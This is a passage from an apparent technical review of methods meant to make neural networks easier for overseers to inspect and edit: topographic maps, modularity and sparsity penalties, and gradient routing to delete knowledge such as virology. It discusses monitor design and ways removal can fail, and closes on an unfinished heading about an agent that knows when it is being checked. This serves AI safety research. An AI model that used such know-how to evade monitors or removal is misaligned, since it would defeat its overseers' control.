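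Face-selective units also appeared in Topo-Omni's language module, where the researchers did not suppress them. Suppressing the units in the vision encoder was enough to stop the model from identifying faces in pictures, but it might have no effect on written questions about faces. An overseer trying to block a dangerous subject would have the same problem if the model could receive the material in several forms.

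### Looking for regions nobody has named

All of these tests start from a category someone has already thought of. AlKhamissi and colleagues also derived categories from the data. They used a separate model to group short video segments by meaning, then kept splitting a group as long as the smaller groups produced more distinctive responses in the sheet. This recovered a face network, as they had hoped, and networks for animals and natural landscapes. In brain scans of 83 people watching the same videos, they found areas that responded to each of the three categories.

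An inspector could use this method to look for functions that nobody had listed in advance, provided that the inputs include examples of them. The labels still need care, because a region labelled "natural landscapes" could be responding partly to one film's lighting or camera work. In the brain-scan comparison, all 105 landscape segments came from one film, and all 135 animal segments came from another. The researchers did not stimulate or suppress the new regions, and they note that a version of the model without topography could also supply the groups.

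### Sixteen units in a vision transformer

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* compares topographic networks with ordinary ones. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza trained ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and about 22 million parameters, to sort photographs into 100 classes. Their version of TopoLoss penalizes squared differences between the weights of neighbouring units. They trained three networks at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

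For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units that responded most strongly to it. They copied the activity of those units from a picture of that class into the network's run on a different picture (activation patching) and measured how much the network's score changed. They then divided this change by the change from patching 16 random units. For example, if patching the chosen units changed the score by 0.9 and patching random ones changed it by 0.3, the ratio would be 3.

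| Network | Strength of the penalty | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0 | 1.68 | 61.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.1 | 2.27 | 61.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 1 | 2.79 | 59.6% |
| TinyViT | 0 | 1.19 | 47.2% |
| TinyViT | 0.1 | 1.42 | 46.2% |
| TinyViT | 0.38 | 1.11 | 47.0% |
| TinyViT | 1 | 1.12 | 45.7% |

Topographic clusters are 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random units. But even without topography, the most active units had 1.68 times the effect of random ones, so the gain from the method is the increase from 1.68 to 2.79, or 66%. The method also reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

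The size of this gain is uncertain. Ranka and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001, but they treat all 60 combinations of class and network as separate measurements. These come from only three networks per setting, and comparing the three network averages gives a p-value of 0.082. In TinyViT, a much smaller transformer with four layers, the ratio peaked at 1.42 and was slightly below the ordinary network's at the two stronger settings. Ranka and colleagues trained only one TinyViT at each strength, and TinyViT differed from the larger model in depth, width and training time, so the reason for the weaker result is unknown.

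It is also doubtful whether the 16 units form a cluster. Ranka and colleagues chose them by activity alone and checked their positions afterwards. On a sheet of 16 by 24 units, the average distance between the chosen units was 10.6 steps in the ordinary network and 9.9 at the strongest setting, 6.1% less. Sixteen units packed into a square would be about 2.1 steps apart on average. At the middle setting, the ratio had already risen to 2.27, but the distance had barely changed. The penalty seems to make the most active units more influential, but most of that effect may have little to do with their location.

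The networks' individual units did not become easier to interpret. Ranka and colleagues scored each unit by

$$M=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the unit's activity across the 100 classes, a measure of how widely it is spread, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, one that responds equally to ten classes scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The average was 0.234 without topography and 0.236 with the strongest penalty. The measure could miss some improvement, because a unit that responds only to fur would get a low score if many of the classes are furry animals.

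Ranka and colleagues also fitted sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to represent a layer's activity using only a few of many features at a time. With the strongest penalty, the average number of active features fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134 out of 2,048, which could mean less superposition. But accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in this number across the nine networks, so some of the fall may reflect a slightly worse classifier. These counts also don't fit the description of the autoencoder, which allows only 32 features to be active at once.

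The patching result is relevant to an overseer mainly for locating a function. It suggests that a small set of units has more influence in a topographic network, but patching only measures the effect those units can have and doesn't test whether the network depends on them. Ranka and colleagues did not ablate the units or measure how patching them affected other classes.

### Redundancy against removability

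A spatial loss makes neighbouring units near copies of each other, so a function is harder to remove. Suppose nine neighbouring units each add 1 to the score for "dog", and the network answers "dog" whenever the score is above 4. Removing one unit leaves a score of 8, so the answer doesn't change. The network stops answering "dog" only once five units are removed. If a single unit supplied all 9 points, removing that unit would be enough.

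The map partly makes up for this. In a well-organized topographic network the nine copies are next to each other, so an inspector who finds one doesn't have to search for the others, as would be necessary in an ordinary network. Widening the cut mostly removes more of the same function until it reaches the edge of the region. Whether the copies are adjacent depends on how the network acquired its map.

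Truong and Hasson, in *Beyond topography* (2026), tested this in ResNet34, a pretrained image classifier, after adding a sheet of 256 units just before the output. They fine-tuned it with a loss that makes either the weights or the responses of neighbouring units similar, and trained five networks for each setting.

| Loss, at the stronger of two settings | Accuracy | Effective dimensionality | Moran's $I$ |
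|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 52.9 | near 0 |
| Similar responses | 89.0% | 1.0 | about 0.3 |
| Similar weights | 89.3% | 21.2 | about 0.72 |

With similar weights, strongly correlated units were close together on the sheet, but with similar responses, almost all the units were strongly correlated, wherever they were. An inspector looking at those correlations would see one region covering the entire sheet and couldn't tell where to stop removing units.

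Those correlations make the units look more interchangeable than they are. Suppose one unit responds to three pictures with 10, 20 and 30, and another responds with 11, 19 and 31. Their correlation is 0.99 because both follow the overall strength of the response, but the small differences between them (1, −1 and 1) may distinguish the classes. When Truong and Hasson scaled the sheet's total activity to the same level for every picture, effective dimensionality in the similar-responses networks rose from 1.0 to 44.3, not far below the 51.6 of ordinary networks. In a pilot test, removing those differences in overall strength lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In the similar-weights networks, the same scaling left dimensionality at about 21, so those networks really had compressed their representation.

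As in Truong and Hasson's smaller classifiers, the networks with similar weights withstood random noise in their output weights better than the ordinary ones. They also resisted deliberate attacks better. The researchers made small changes to the pixels of 100 typical pictures, calculated to mislead the network. At the stronger setting, 50% of the pictures kept their correct label at every strength of attack tested, compared with 25% for ordinary networks.

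The noise test is only indirect evidence that a function would be hard to remove, because it disturbs many connections slightly instead of deleting a region. Truong and Hasson did not remove units and left pruning to future research. The pruning by Deb and colleagues is still the closest thing to direct evidence.

Suppressing a tenth of Topo-Omni's face units was enough to stop it from identifying faces, possibly because pushing a unit in the wrong direction can cancel the contribution of its copies. If one of the nine "dog" units is pushed to −8, the total falls to 0 even though the other eight are intact. Suppression can therefore work on a few units where switching them off would fail, but the copies remain, and the ability returns as soon as the push stops.

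Redundancy also limits how much a monitor gains by reading a whole region. Averaging $n$ units that each have the same $d'$ gives

$$d'_{\text{average}}=d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their random fluctuations. For 100 units with a $d'$ of 0.36, the average would have a $d'$ of 3.6 if the fluctuations were independent, but only 0.79 if their correlation were 0.2. Neighbours that fluctuate together repeat much of the same information, so a monitor might do better with units from several parts of the sheet.

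### Whether any of this applies to dangerous functions

These experiments are mostly evidence about locating functions and steering a model while it runs. They are weaker evidence about removing functions, because suppression and patching leave the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of Topo-Omni could restore its ability to identify faces by leaving out the added vector. Neither team permanently deleted a region, tried to retrain a lost ability, or tested a monitor.

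No one appears to have published a test of a topographic model on a dangerous function. The interventions covered faces, bodies, scenes, objects and ordinary classes of photographs. Theory of mind comes closest to a safety concern, since a model that deceives someone has to keep track of what that person believes. But the theory-of-mind network was the weakest of Topo-Omni's three cognitive networks, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did not try to stimulate or suppress it.

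## Penalties on long, cross-cluster and surplus connections

A spatial loss makes neighbouring units alike, but it doesn't stop distant regions from depending on one another. An inspector who removes a region from a topographic network may disturb every region that receives its output. Some researchers therefore penalize connections between groups of units, connections that span a long distance, or connections beyond the number the network needs. They hope that a network with fewer connections between its parts will be easier to take apart. These penalties change the wiring, but it is much less certain that the resulting parts have separate functions, and nearly all the evidence comes from small networks.

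### How well does a network split?

To measure how easily a network divides into groups, one can treat it as a graph in which each unit is a point and each weight is a link. The strength of a link is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division into $k$ groups by its normalized cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

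$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the total strength of each unit's links, summed over the units in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice. A low score means the groups are nearly independent.

Suppose units a and b feed units c and d. The links a–c and b–d have strength 3, and the links a–d and b–c have strength 1.

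| Groups | Strength of links between groups | Volumes | Normalized cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 8 and 8 | $2/8+2/8=0.5$ |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 6 | 8 and 8 | $6/8+6/8=1.5$ |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 4 | 4 and 12 | $4/4+4/12=1.33$ |

The best division keeps the strong links inside the groups. Splitting off a single unit scores badly because all of that unit's links leave its group. Dividing the normalized cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, which is 25% for the best division here. A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so researchers use a standard clustering algorithm to find a good one.

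*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applies this measure to image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units. Pruning at the end of training removed 90% of the weights. The paper compares each network with 320 copies in which the weights within each layer were shuffled. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement, so it shows how much clustering comes from sparsity alone. Each condition had ten networks, each divided into four groups.

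| Training data | Dropout | Normalized cut | Average for shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Pictures of clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Pictures of clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
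| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of these differences are statistically convincing but small. Even in the most clusterable condition, about 43% of a group's link strength led outside the group, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The 2020 paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

In another experiment in the same paper, networks had to memorize arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. Those that succeeded had a normalized cut of 1.88, the same as the networks that had learned to recognize clothing without dropout. Those that failed were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns something, even though random labels contain no subjects or skills to divide among them. An inspector who finds a cluster in a network's weights cannot assume that it has a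 recognizable function.

In 2021, Filan and colleagues extended the measurements to larger image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. These were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. They also trained small networks to output the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, a task in which separate units could read each digit. These networks differed more from their shuffled copies than networks that saw the same digit twice, but their absolute normalized cut was no lower. Independent subtasks may therefore encourage clusters, though not enough to split a network cleanly.

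### Training for a low cut

The normalized cut depends on a choice of groups, which makes it awkward to use as a training penalty. Filan and colleagues penalized a related quantity that doesn't, computed from the normalized Laplacian $D^{-1}(D-A)$, where $A$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal table of each unit's total link strength. If the Laplacian's $k$-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the graph can be divided into $k$ groups with few links between them.

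In the four-unit example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The second happens to equal the best normalized cut in this symmetrical graph. If the weak links shrink from 1 to 0.1, both fall to about 0.06. Gradient descent can therefore weaken the connections between groups by lowering the second eigenvalue, while the task loss preserves the connections that the network needs.

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 64 units that classified handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, then measured the normalized cut for 12 groups.

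| Penalty | Pruned | Normalized cut | Average for shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the trained networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights without grouping them better than chance would. With pruning, it grouped the weights better than chance would but reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, and about 46% of the link strength still crossed group boundaries.

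Starting training from a clustered network takes less computation. Filan and colleagues gave each unit one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the initial weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same because only about a tenth of them connect units with the same tag. This increased clustering in fully connected networks with no loss of accuracy, but had much less effect in convolutional ones.

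### Blocks chosen in advance

Because of permutation symmetry, a developer can decide before training which units of a fully connected layer will form a group. Golechha, Cope and Schoots penalized links between groups with an "enmeshment loss" (*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, 2024) and reported that the groups learned disjoint, smaller circuits for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Golechha later withdrew the paper. A longer study by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, 2025) still found smaller circuits but no increase in specialization.

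The 2025 method measures clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays inside the groups, and subtracts it from the ordinary training loss:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{\text{same group}}w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}w_{ij}^2},\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

For the four units a, b, c and d in their best division, $C=(9+9)/(9+9+1+1)=0.9$. Squaring penalizes one large link between groups more than several small ones. The groups are consecutive blocks of equal size, usually four per layer. An overseer would therefore know each block's boundaries before training, though not what the block would learn.

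The penalty separates the weights very effectively. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a 70-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text. With four groups, $C$ rose from 0.24, about what chance would give, to 0.97 after two passes through the data. But they applied the penalty only to individual weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks. Each group of units in one layer still adds its output to the residual stream, where it is available to units in any group of the next layer. A module several layers deep would need matching groups in successive matrices, and the attention layers would also have to preserve the boundaries between groups.

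To measure circuits in the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the researchers removed weights step by step for each category as long as performance held up. The remaining circuits had 33% to 90% more parameters (61% on average) in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, so clustering made a typical circuit a little under 40% smaller. That would save an inspector some work, but a smaller circuit can still share most of its parameters with other circuits.

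The researchers tested specialization by ablation, switching off one block to see whether recognizing a category required it, and switching off all the others to see whether that block was enough. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one block was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another could recognize ships nearly on its own. The ordinary network's blocks specialized in categories just as much, although the clustered network's separation looks like what an overseer would want.

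Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-1B on chemistry questions and tested whether different blocks handled different kinds of problem. They found hardly any specialization with or without the penalty, and the model trained with it performed worse. As with Béna and Goodman's pair of modules, having few connections between groups was not enough to make the groups specialize.

The results for GPT-2 and Pythia are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a single block usually can't handle a sample of text alone, however the model was trained. But in an appendix they report that only about 1% of samples were too hard for every block alone in the modular model, compared with about 30% in the ordinary model. If the appendix is right, several blocks can often produce the same answer separately. Those blocks would be independent but not specialized, and if an overseer deleted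 one, the others could still produce the answer.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some loss of ability. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, and networks in superposition store features along such directions. Golechha and colleagues point out that splitting a layer into blocks replaces one large exponential with a sum of small ones. By this reasoning, if an undivided layer had room for 10,000 features, each quarter of it would have room for 10 (the fourth root of 10,000), and the four quarters together would hold 40. Real networks could lose far less, because they may not use all the available room and other layers can compensate. An inspector would have far fewer candidate features to search through, but only because the layer could represent fewer of them. On an easy task, modular addition (addition that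 wraps around, as on a clock), a one-layer transformer achieved perfect accuracy while keeping its blocks completely separate.

### Charging for length

Golechha and colleagues draw the boundaries themselves. Brain-inspired modular training, introduced by Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, lets boundaries emerge from a cost on long connections. The method gives every unit a position in space, with each layer in its own row, and charges each weight for its size times its length:

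$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two units that the weight connects. A similar penalty applies to each unit's bias. Because the penalty on a weight grows with distance, a long connection must contribute more to the task than a short one to avoid being pushed to zero. If all the distances were equal, this would be the common L1 penalty, which pushes weak connections towards zero wherever they are.

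Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but can't move the units it joins, so Liu and colleagues swap units within a layer when this lowers the penalty. Suppose units P and Q are at the left and right of one layer, and R and S are at the left and right of the next. The two sides are 2 steps apart, the layers are 0.5 apart, and a connection's length is its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance. P connects to S and Q connects to R, so both connections run from one side to the other. R and S each send their output to a unit T above the midpoint.

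| Connection | Weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after swapping R and S | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P–S | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Q–R | 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| R–T | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| S–T | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 15.5 | | 5.5 |

The swap leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Gradient descent could reach an equivalent layout only by gradually turning R into a copy of S and S into a copy of R, and the network's answers would probably get worse on the way. Trying every ordering would take too long, so in most of their experiments Liu and colleagues paused every 200 training steps, picked the units with the largest total weights, and swapped each with whichever unit in its layer would reduce the penalty most.

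### What the modules did in toy tasks

Liu and colleagues drew the trained networks as diagrams, and in several tasks the structure is easy to see. For example, they trained a network with four inputs to calculate $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula, and neither part used the other's inputs. The network's structure matches its function in this case, but the formulas share no inputs or intermediate results, which makes them about the easiest pair of functions to separate.

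When a task doesn't divide so neatly, a visible module may not perform a separate function. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one was removed. The network probably uses each module to narrow down the answer and needs all three to settle on one number. Liu and colleagues instead compare the modules to voters who correct each other's errors, but a majority vote among three should usually survive the loss of one voter. An overseer could easily find these modules but couldn't use them to remove one ability and keep another.

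In tasks measured by accuracy, the penalty had little effect. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three simple tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. In tasks that required precise numbers, the error remained small but grew by a factor of about 8 for one set of formulas and about 11 for another. All the experiments ran on an ordinary computer processor in two hours or less. The only transformer had two layers and a single attention head, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method remains effective at larger scale.

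Reproducibility is another concern. When the researchers changed the starting weights by random amounts, typically about one millionth, most modules stayed in the same positions but the trained network's later connections were quite different. Different random starting weights produced more varied layouts. As with topographic maps, an inspector would have to redraw the diagram for each new network.

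### Does shorter wiring speed up the search for circuits?

A readable diagram is useful only while the network is small. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method also helps an automatic search. He trained digit classifiers in five ways and used activation patching to look for the units that detect circles. The search copied one unit's activation at a time from the network's run on an 8 into its run on a 3, and from its run on a 6 into its run on a 5. It kept the units that brought the output closest to the network's output for the 8 or the 6. A second search looked for units that detect straight lines.

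The gap in the table is the difference between the scores the full network assigns to the possible digits and those the circuit assigns alone, so a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. Circuit size and search time are for the circle task.

| Training penalty | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Connections kept in the circuit | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% | 95.4 |
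| L1 only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% | 94.3 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% | 94.8 |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% | 94.3 |
| L1, distance and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% | 93.8 |

Nainani concludes that brain-inspired modular training significantly improves the search. His figures support this for circuit size but not for speed. The full method was only about 2% faster than training with no penalty, presumably because the search tested every unit either way. Most of the gain in faithfulness came from the plain L1 penalty. For straight lines, the difference between L1 alone and the full method was well within the margin of error. Penalizing distance and swapping units did make the circuits about a third as large as those from L1 alone.

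Swapping raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower. The circuits also may not detect circles at all. An 8 has strokes on the left that a 3 lacks, so units that detect those strokes would pass the same test. Showing that a circuit detects circles would require different evidence, such as its responses to circles and left-hand strokes presented separately.

### Finding modules in a trained agent

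Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agents moved around small grids. Some had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and others had to go to the correct one of two keys. The network that chose each move had two hidden layers of 32 units. It is small enough to draw, but it is still a useful test of whether software can find the modules without a person's help.

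Soligo and colleagues changed the penalty so that it grows with the logarithm of a weight's size and length. A plain L1 penalty is the same for two connections of weight 1 as for one of weight 2. At a distance of 1, the logarithmic penalty is $2\ln 2=1.39$ for the two connections and $\ln 3=1.10$ for the single one, so it favors fewer, stronger connections. After training with the penalty and swapping units, the researchers pruned the weakest connections and trained the network further without the penalty to recover performance.

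In the obstacle tasks, separate modules formed for horizontal and vertical movement, with a third for depth in the three-dimensional version. The inputs and outputs also changed position, so that the input for an object's horizontal position ended up near the outputs for moving left and right. With a strong penalty, the modules became completely independent. In the key task they never became completely independent, because horizontal and vertical movement both depended on which key was correct. A shared input like this could also keep a dangerous function connected to harmless ones, however strong the penalty.

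To find modules automatically, the researchers started from the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of dividing a graph into communities. On its own, it tended to split modules at layer boundaries, so they added a step that merges neighbouring pieces when this improves the sum of two scores. One score, isolation, is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it. The other measures how well the division by weights agrees with a division based on which units are active together. Merging raised isolation by about 17% and agreement by about 34%. Unlike the normalized cut, this procedure uses some evidence of function to set boundaries.

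Soligo and colleagues then tested what the modules do by changing their weights before running the agent. This confirmed that modules found by the software corresponded to movement along particular axes, which nobody had to specify in advance. Intervening on the weights gives stronger evidence than a tidy diagram does. But an axis of movement is a natural division in a grid world, and it is much harder to say what the equivalent would be in a language model.

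Stronger penalties moderately reduced the agents' success and made the networks rely more on information about the goal and less on information about the obstacles. A penalty meant to make a model easier to inspect could therefore remove the connections that make it cautious. If situations that call for caution are rare, this loss might barely affect average reward.

### Transformers with almost no connections

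Nainani's results suggest that having few connections may help more than having short ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

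Limiting each unit to a few connections discourages superposition. To spread a concept over fifty units, a network needs connections to write to all fifty and more connections to read from them. Under the limit, a network performs better if the concept has its own unit. The method doesn't assign units to groups or positions, so an inspector still has to search for each circuit.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. They used pruning to find the circuit for each task. An optimization procedure looked for the smallest set of units that could still do the task to a fixed standard. It replaced every other unit's activity with that unit's average value, which removes the information the unit carries about the current input. The researchers then counted the remaining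 connections, and did the same for ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. The sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense models' circuits.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One unit in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the mark that opened the string and the second to copy its type to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers kept only this circuit, but not when they ablated only this circuit. Identifying the circuit therefore locates the function, which was not true of the clusters in Golechha's language models.

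Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. The model estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long text would dilute the signal, and found that this could make the model err. An overseer would want to predict dangerous behaviour in the same way, though choosing between two brackets is very different from such behaviour.

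The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little speed when the zeros are scattered. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

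Even a perfectly clear circuit may be hard to remove safely. For example, the unit that detects quotation marks is probably useful for much more than closing strings.

Since nobody is likely to accept such a drawback in a leading model, Gao and colleagues also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model and a set of bridges, linear maps that translate the activity at each stage of the dense model into activity in the sparse model and back. The two models must stay compatible enough for a computation to begin in one and continue in the other. An experimenter can then change a unit with a clear meaning in the sparse model, translate the change through a bridge, and check whether the dense model's answer changes as expected.

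In early tests with small models, such changes moved the dense model's answers in the expected direction, though the match was imperfect. Bridges would let a developer keep the dense model with its abilities intact. But the dense model could reach the same answers by a route the sparse model lacks, which an inspector relying on the sparse model would miss.

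## Gradient routing: choosing which parameters learn from which data

Golechha and colleagues fixed the boundaries of their blocks before training but could not choose what each block would learn. Gradient routing lets the developer choose both. The developer sets aside part of the network for one kind of material, such as virology, and controls which parameters change when the network trains on it. After training, the developer can delete that part without searching for it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

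Both versions need labelled examples of the unwanted material. A developer with these labels could simply leave the labelled texts out of the training data (data filtering). Gradient routing is therefore worth the extra effort only if it removes something that filtering leaves behind.

### One training step

In selective gradient masking, the forget data are the texts whose knowledge the final model should lose, and the retain data are the texts whose knowledge it should keep. Texts that a classifier can't confidently label as either stay unlabelled. The parameters are also split into forget parameters, the small part that the developer will delete, and retain parameters, which are the rest.

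| Training text | Parameters that run | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All | Forget parameters only |
| Labelled retain data | Retain parameters only | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabelled data | All | All |

Suppose the developer wants a model that knows no virology. When a training paragraph is labelled as virology, the whole network still predicts each next token, and the training code computes the gradient for every parameter as usual. It then sets the gradients of the retain parameters to zero, so only the forget parameters learn from the paragraph.

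When a paragraph is labelled as cookery, the training procedure sets the forget parameters to zero before the network makes its predictions. The rest of the network has to predict without them, which prepares it for their deletion. An unlabelled paragraph gets an ordinary training step. When training ends, the developer deletes the forget parameters by permanently setting them to zero.

### Two places to block a gradient

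Cloud and colleagues block the gradient at a different point. A computer calculates gradients backwards, starting from the loss and working towards the input. At each unit $v$, it adds up the signals from all the later units $u$ that $v$ feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each signal by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ from one training example to the next:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

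Setting $\alpha=1$ everywhere gives ordinary training, and no gradient passes through wherever $\alpha=0$. The $\alpha$ weights apply only in the backward pass, so they don't affect how the network computes its predictions.

Stopping the gradient at a hidden unit blocks updates to its incoming weights but not to its outgoing ones. Suppose a chain has one hidden unit, with an input of 2, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so the unit's activation is 6. Suppose also that raising the output by 1 would raise the loss by 1. The gradient is then 6 for the outgoing weight and $0.5\times2=1$ for the incoming one. Stopping the gradient at the hidden unit changes the incoming weight's gradient to 0 but leaves the outgoing weight's at 6, because that weight lies between the unit and the loss. Forget data can therefore still alter the outgoing weights of a unit that the developer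 means to keep. Selective gradient masking instead calculates both gradients, then sets both to zero.

Stopping the signal also affects earlier layers. If forget parameters in an earlier layer helped produce the input of 2, part of their gradient would be blocked at the hidden unit, and they would learn from an incomplete signal. Masking the parameters' gradients at the end of the backward pass avoids this. Cloud and colleagues also masked only a few layers, whereas Shilov and colleagues masked all of them.

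### Digits, California and forests

In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for the digits 5–9 and 0.32 for 0–4. It produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

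The split also required a penalty that keeps the 32 numbers small. Without the penalty, an ordinary network trained only on 5–9 encoded the digits 0–4 as well as the ones it had seen, with an error of 0.08 for both. All digits consist of similar strokes, so the network could represent digits that were left out of its training data. Filtering training data could fail in the same way for a dangerous subject that shares most of its concepts with harmless ones.

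The second experiment gave a meaning to one coordinate of the residual stream, where coordinates are normally arbitrary. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to the first coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Changing the coordinate's value while the model was running made the model write about California.

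In the third experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added 64 units to each of the first five layers and routed words to them according to how typical each word was of the forest stories. They routed "tree" fully, "bird" partially, and "the" almost not at all. After training, they deleted the added units and repaired some of the damage by training briefly on 64 other stories.

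They also varied the share of forest stories that were labelled, and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. With incomplete labels, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports increases of about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering when half the stories were labelled. With complete labels, filtering held up best against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data routed.

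Preliminary measurements suggest that this method does more than suppress words. Suppression could be part of the explanation because, for the most typical words, Cloud and colleagues set $\alpha$ to −0.75 in the original units, which trains those units to predict the words badly. If it were the whole explanation, the damage should be concentrated in the routed words. But compared with a model trained only on the other stories, the routed model had a higher loss on the forest stories' remaining words and a lower loss on the routed words.

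Cloud and colleagues then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units was not selective at first, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text, followed by two virology samples. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on virology was almost as large (0.17) when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the effect extended to other tokens.

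### An agent that knows when it is being checked

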